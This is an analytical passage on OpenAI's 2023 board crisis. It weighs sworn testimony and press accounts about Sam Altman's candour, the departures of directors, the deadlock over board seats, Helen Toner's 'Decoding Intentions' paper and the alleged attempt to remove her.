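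But Murati also called her concerns "completely management related", and she testified that the directors had not followed a process that could be trusted. In 2024 she had said that she gave the directors feedback only when they came to her, and that Altman had already heard all of it. Toner remembers Murati's role as much larger. She testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had materially advanced the directors' own concerns. She was scathing about Murati's reluctance to tell her staff this after the removal, saying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

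The LessWrong evaluation treated Toner's claim about two executives, Sutskever and Murati, as one person's word against another's. Sworn testimony has since confirmed much of it. Both executives gave the directors critical accounts of Altman, and both have now questioned his honesty in their own testimony. Toner had also said that both thought Altman was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI. Sutskever's testimony supports this about his own view, but Murati's does not go that far.

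One of Murati's complaints was about what the directors were allowed to hear. According to Hagey, Altman responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until Murati said she would not share her feedback with the board. If this is accurate, Altman was discouraging a senior executive from speaking to the people who supervised him. Sutskever's memo included a section on retaliation against Murati and mentioned meetings that Diane Yoon had attended, but he never asked Yoon about them.

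Sutskever said he had not checked the memo because he "fully believed" Murati. He did not know whether the directors had talked to the people he suggested. He still thought second-hand information could be useful, but had come to see it as "an invitation for further investigation". The New Yorker's reporters found no single conclusive piece of evidence in the memos, only an accumulation of smaller alleged deceptions, such as offering the same job to two people.

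The claim about Altman's previous job shows the risk of relying on such material. Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and he did not ask Lightcap about it. On the podcast in 2024, Toner said that Y Combinator had fired Altman, and cited press reports. Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, replied that it had told Altman to choose between running it and working full-time at OpenAI, and that he agreed to leave. The LessWrong evaluation rated Toner's claim false on that basis. Some readers objected that such an ultimatum is not very different from being fired. That is a fair point about the word, but Murati's third-hand account provides no evidence for either side.

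The directors knew about four of the five incidents without the memo. They knew firsthand that nobody had told them about ChatGPT, Toner had found out about the missing approvals, an employee had told McCauley about India, and D'Angelo had asked about the fund. They learned of the fifth, involving GPT-4 Turbo, from Murati's screenshots, and she has since repeated that allegation under oath.

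## Who sat on the board, who left in 2023, and the dispute over Toner's seat

Three of OpenAI's nine directors left during 2023, and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. By the autumn, a change in one seat could determine whether the board had the votes to dismiss Altman. Toner came to believe that he was trying to choose his own overseers. Altman saw the same disputes as being about conflicts of interest and a director who had publicly criticised OpenAI.

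### The three departures

Reid Hoffman co-founded Inflection, an AI lab that competed with OpenAI, in 2022, while he was an OpenAI director. In messages from that October, which Heath published, Sutskever wrote that he "felt betrayed". Altman was more forgiving, writing that Hoffman had supported OpenAI when no one else would, had been instrumental in the first Microsoft deal and was "generally a good board member", but that the appeal of calling himself a co-founder had led him into a careless decision. Hoffman left the board in March 2023, publicly citing possible conflicts with his investments in AI companies.

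Hoffman served on OpenAI's board from March 2018 to March 2023, and Shivon Zilis from March 2019 to March 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), an earlier ruling in Musk's lawsuit. The order also states that Hoffman had sat on Microsoft's board since 2017, so for all five years he was a director of both OpenAI and the company that became its largest investor. The judge was reciting the plaintiffs' claims and made no finding about the dates, but Zilis was one of the plaintiffs and presumably knew when she had resigned.

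Zilis had twins with Musk while she was a director. Robertson and colleagues reported Brockman's testimony that he learned who the father was from "public reporting". Zilis eventually told him she had conceived the twins through IVF and that her relationship with Musk was "entirely platonic". Some directors wanted her to leave, but she stayed because Brockman, Altman and Sutskever trusted her. That changed when Musk began to set up his own AI company. On 25 February 2023 Altman called Zilis to tell her she had to leave the board, and she texted a friend that "E's effort has become well known". Musk started xAI the next month.

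Will Hurd's departure is less well documented. He announced his run for the Republican presidential nomination in June 2023 and, according to most accounts, left the board in July. He ended his campaign in October but did not return to the board.

### How the votes added up

Under the bylaws, a simple majority of the directors could remove any one of them. The three who worked for OpenAI (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) kept their seats throughout the year while the number of outside directors fell from six to three.

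| Stage | Directors | Votes needed | Who could act without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 9 | 5 | Any five of the six outside directors |
| After Hoffman and Zilis left | 7 | 4 | The four outside directors, if they all agreed |
| After Hurd left | 6 | 4 | Neither the three insiders nor the three outsiders |
| If Toner had left too | 5 | 3 | The three insiders |

Once the board was down to six, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could remove Altman only if Brockman or Sutskever joined them. Altman needed the vote of at least one outside director to remove Toner, even if Brockman and Sutskever both voted with him. Each group of three could also block the other's candidates for new directors.

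In a comment that Willison (2023) quoted days after Altman's removal, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing sympathetic directors. Gwern believed that Altman and the other directors all knew this, and that this was why they had been unable to agree on replacements.

Gwern's argument depends on Sutskever voting with Altman. But Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, so the majority of three might have failed at the first serious test. Altman presumably did not know that, so the argument explains what he could have hoped to gain better than it predicts what would have happened.

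### The search for new directors

The directors discussed at least four AI safety researchers as possible board members, according to Heath. They were Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment; Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy.

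In her deposition, Toner agreed with a lawyer that Altman had been "dragging his feet". She said he had "contributed to us significantly being deadlocked" over adding a safety expert, and that the people he proposed instead mostly had "a commercial startup background". McCauley testified that the failure to add independent directors and a safety expert "exacerbated our concerns" about him.

Altman had a reasonable case for wanting directors with commercial experience. OpenAI had become one of the fastest-growing companies in the world within months, and few of its outside directors had run anything comparable. Sutskever later blamed the hurried removal on the board's inexperience. Toner's phrase "contributed to" is also consistent with a deadlock in which she and her allies blocked his candidates as firmly as he blocked theirs.

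Bret Taylor was one of the candidates Altman had wanted on the board before the crisis. McCauley recalled, with several warnings about her memory, that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor, and that Taylor himself may have raised the concern that he had known Altman for a very long time and had many connections to him. When Taylor was proposed again as part of the deal to bring Altman back, she doubted that he could make disinterested decisions about Altman. He became chairman anyway and helped oversee the WilmerHale review. McCauley's doubt does not show that he handled the review unfairly, and she and Toner had taken part in asking him to serve.

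Christiano, one of the safety candidates, also eventually joined the board. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appointed him as a director in September 2026 and put him on its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Taylor welcomed him as someone who would strengthen oversight. The Foundation had by then agreed on governance commitments with two state attorneys general, so the appointment is poor evidence of what Altman would have accepted in 2023.

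### D'Angelo's product and Hurd's campaign

In her testimony about board seats, Toner went into the most detail about Adam D'Angelo. His company, Quora, offered Poe, which let people use chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. She thought he had started to take his board role more seriously after the directors saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022.

Over the following months the directors tried to agree on which conflicts of interest were acceptable, because many directors and candidates had ties to AI companies. Toner testified that they decided a director could not be closely involved with a company that was training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. This would rule out close involvement with Inflection but allow it with Poe, since Quora used other companies' models rather than training its own.

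In April 2023, Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down, and asked whether the others agreed. Toner replied that Poe did not meet the test they had discussed. Brockman then offered another reason for D'Angelo to leave, saying that his being both a customer and a director was causing communication difficulties inside OpenAI.

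Toner persuaded Altman by phone to raise the problem with D'Angelo before anyone removed him, and the matter seemed to go away. She later learned that the conversation with D'Angelo either had not happened or had not dealt with the problem. Altman had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to get rid of a director who had become more active.

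Toner's account is coherent, and the change of reasons is suspicious, but the test she describes was narrow. A director whose company buys from OpenAI can learn about OpenAI's prices and unreleased models, and might use that knowledge when negotiating with OpenAI or its rivals. Poe also competed with ChatGPT for users, regardless of who had trained its models. An ordinary company might well have asked such a director to choose between the two roles.

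Zilis's case makes it harder to believe that either group acted only on principle. Altman and Brockman had kept her on though other directors objected to her tie to Musk, which was a far more personal conflict than a customer relationship. They seem to have judged conflicts at least as much by whether they trusted the director as by any rule. The outside directors may have done the same, since D'Angelo was becoming the sort of colleague they wanted and they had reason to be lenient with him.

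Toner testified that Altman wanted to give what she believed was several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign, and expected Hurd to "come back onto the board" afterwards. Heath describes Hurd as a congressman who was in talks to join the board at the time, but Hurd had left Congress before he first became a director in 2021. Toner's account fits his 2023 presidential campaign.

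Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman that the donation seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped it. Toner thought the idea showed "total disregard for the board's independence". A director who owed part of his campaign's funding to the chief executive would have found it awkward to judge him. But the other directors knew about the plan in time to stop it, and Altman gave way, so it looks more like poor judgement about what independence requires than a secret attempt to buy a vote.

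### What "Decoding Intentions" argued

In October 2023 Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper for CSET, her research group at Georgetown. It dealt mainly with how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Its central idea, the costly signal, comes from research on international relations. CSET's executive summary defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss "if they back down". For example, a company's promise to test a model carefully means more if breaking it would lose the company money or customers than if nobody would notice.

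The paper distinguished four ways to make a signal costly:

- **Tying hands:** making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a pledge to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs:** paying at the outset, for example by building expensive testing facilities.
- **Installment costs:** accepting a price that falls due later, such as continuing checks on AI systems.
- **Reducible costs:** paying at first but possibly recovering the money over time, as with investment in models that people can interpret more easily.

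Toner and her co-authors applied these ideas in case studies of military AI, governments' promises to develop AI in line with democratic values, and companies' releases of large language models. The dispute arose from the last case study, which compared OpenAI's release of GPT-4 with Anthropic's release of its chatbot, Claude.

OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4 that described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. The paper said that researchers interested in those risks had received the card well, but that it had been less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had responded to ChatGPT by trying to speed up or get around their own safety reviews. Google, for instance, had created a "green lane" for faster releases. The paper compared this to the race to the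 bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. It also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over copyright, working conditions for the people who labelled its data, and how easily users could bypass its safeguards.

The paper was more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Anthropic had held Claude back until another company released a similarly capable product, giving up possible revenue. The paper described that lost revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's safety commitments more credible. According to its most quoted line, Anthropic had shown that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

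Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same explanation in 2026. According to NDTV, he said the company had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back to avoid starting an arms race. His account supports the paper's description of Anthropic's motives, though he has an obvious interest in giving it.

The paper was also fairer to OpenAI than the quoted line suggests. Toner and her co-authors noted that OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous research preview, and that it used an older model already in wide circulation, which presumably explained the lighter safety testing. Altman later defended his failure to tell the board about the launch with much the same facts.

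A casual reader could have missed the passage. Neither the executive summary nor CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, a one-page version for policymakers, names OpenAI or Anthropic. Gwern, whom Willison quoted, called the section "an inoffensive page in a paper no one read". But a director's criticism can do damage even if few people read it, provided one of them is a regulator or a journalist.

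### The attempt to remove Toner

Altman objected in an email that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating it, according to Futurism, which summarised a New York Times report. He also confronted Toner and told her that she had harmed the company by criticising it so publicly. His concern about the investigation deserves to be taken seriously, because investigators could have quoted Toner against the company. Outsiders had already complained that ChatGPT set off a careless race, but a director putting her name to that complaint gave it new authority.

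Toner at first defended the paper. She then told the board she wished she had phrased parts of it better, and explained that she had been writing for an academic audience and had not expected the public to read it. She apologised for not anticipating how people might see it, but did not withdraw the paper's argument.

Altman then approached other directors individually about replacing her. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relayed the New Yorker's account that he had set directors against one another to force her out. He allegedly told at least one director that McCauley thought Toner should go. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes a New York Times account in which McCauley, when colleagues asked her whether this was true, said it was "absolutely false".

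In early reports, the Wall Street Journal's sources said that Altman had "left a misleading perception" of another director's view, while the New Yorker's source accused him of lying. Someone familiar with Altman's side told the New Yorker that he admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in how he tried to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board. Altman might have mistaken a sympathetic remark from McCauley for agreement, or he might have made up her agreement.

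In 2024 the LessWrong evaluation called the evidence "equivocal" and leaned slightly towards Altman, mainly because Toner was the only named person making the allegation and several people with access to more information still supported him. McCauley has since supported the allegation under oath, answering yes when a lawyer asked whether one reason for removing Altman was his "misrepresentation" that she had said Toner should "obviously leave the board". The wording was again the lawyer's, and although McCauley is the best witness to what she herself said, she is a weaker witness to what Altman told the others unless he said it in front of her.

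Sutskever's testimony complicates Toner's account. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, he said he had found the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He remembered its praise for Anthropic, but not its criticism of OpenAI. He and Altman had discussed asking her to leave, and he had expressed support for it "at least at one point". Within weeks he voted with her to dismiss Altman, so he had no obvious reason to invent an objection that made her look worse.

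His testimony shows that Altman was not alone in thinking the paper was a problem. If Brockman also agreed, Altman had three of the four votes he needed, and either D'Angelo or McCauley could have supplied the fourth. A false report that McCauley was already in favour would have been very useful to Altman at that point. It could also have influenced Sutskever. The published excerpts do not show when he expressed support or what he then believed about McCauley's position.

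### An attempt to control the board, or a run of ordinary disputes?

From April to October, the chief executive appears to have been trying to shape the board that supervised him. He tried to remove one active outside director and then another, resisted the safety experts they favoured, proposed friends and founders instead, and considered a large gift to a man he expected to return to the board. Each step would have made it harder for the outside directors to act against him.

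The departures in early 2023 do not fit well with the idea that Altman had a plan to control the board. He lost Hoffman, whom he valued, and pushed out Zilis, whom he trusted, though neither was likely to vote against him. Both had ties to companies that competed with OpenAI, and he seems to have treated those conflicts of interest as real even when the result did not help him. More likely, his interest in the board's composition grew as the board shrank and D'Angelo and Toner became more troublesome to him.

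The dispute over the paper was also partly a real disagreement about a director's duty of loyalty. A director of an ordinary company who publicly praised a rival's conduct over her own company's would probably face calls to resign. Toner owed her loyalty to a charity whose purpose was to benefit humanity, and honest criticism of the AI industry could serve that purpose even when it embarrassed OpenAI. But she could have raised the criticism with the board first, which might have changed what OpenAI did. Reasonable directors could have disagreed about whether she should stay.

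Altman was entitled to argue that Toner should leave, but not to misreport one director's opinion to another to get the votes. The claim about McCauley therefore matters more than the merits of *Decoding Intentions*, and McCauley's sworn answer makes it more likely than not that Altman at least gave a false impression of her view. It is less certain that he did so deliberately. Toner has said that by late October she and others were already talking seriously about dismissing him, so the attempt to remove her cannot have started those talks, and the directors were already inclined to think the worst of his conduct when they judged it.

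Written records could settle much of this. The April 2023 emails would show exactly what Altman and Brockman said about D'Angelo, and minutes from the preceding months would show whether the directors had agreed on the test Toner described. Candidate lists and interview notes would show who blocked whom. For the attempt to remove Toner, the most useful records would be any messages between Altman and McCauley about the paper, and the notes the directors compared after he had spoken to each of them. If McCauley had told Altman that Toner's position was becoming difficult, he may only have exaggerated. If she had said nothing of the kind, and two directors separately wrote down that he quoted her as wanting Toner out, his account would be very hard to explain as a misunderstanding.
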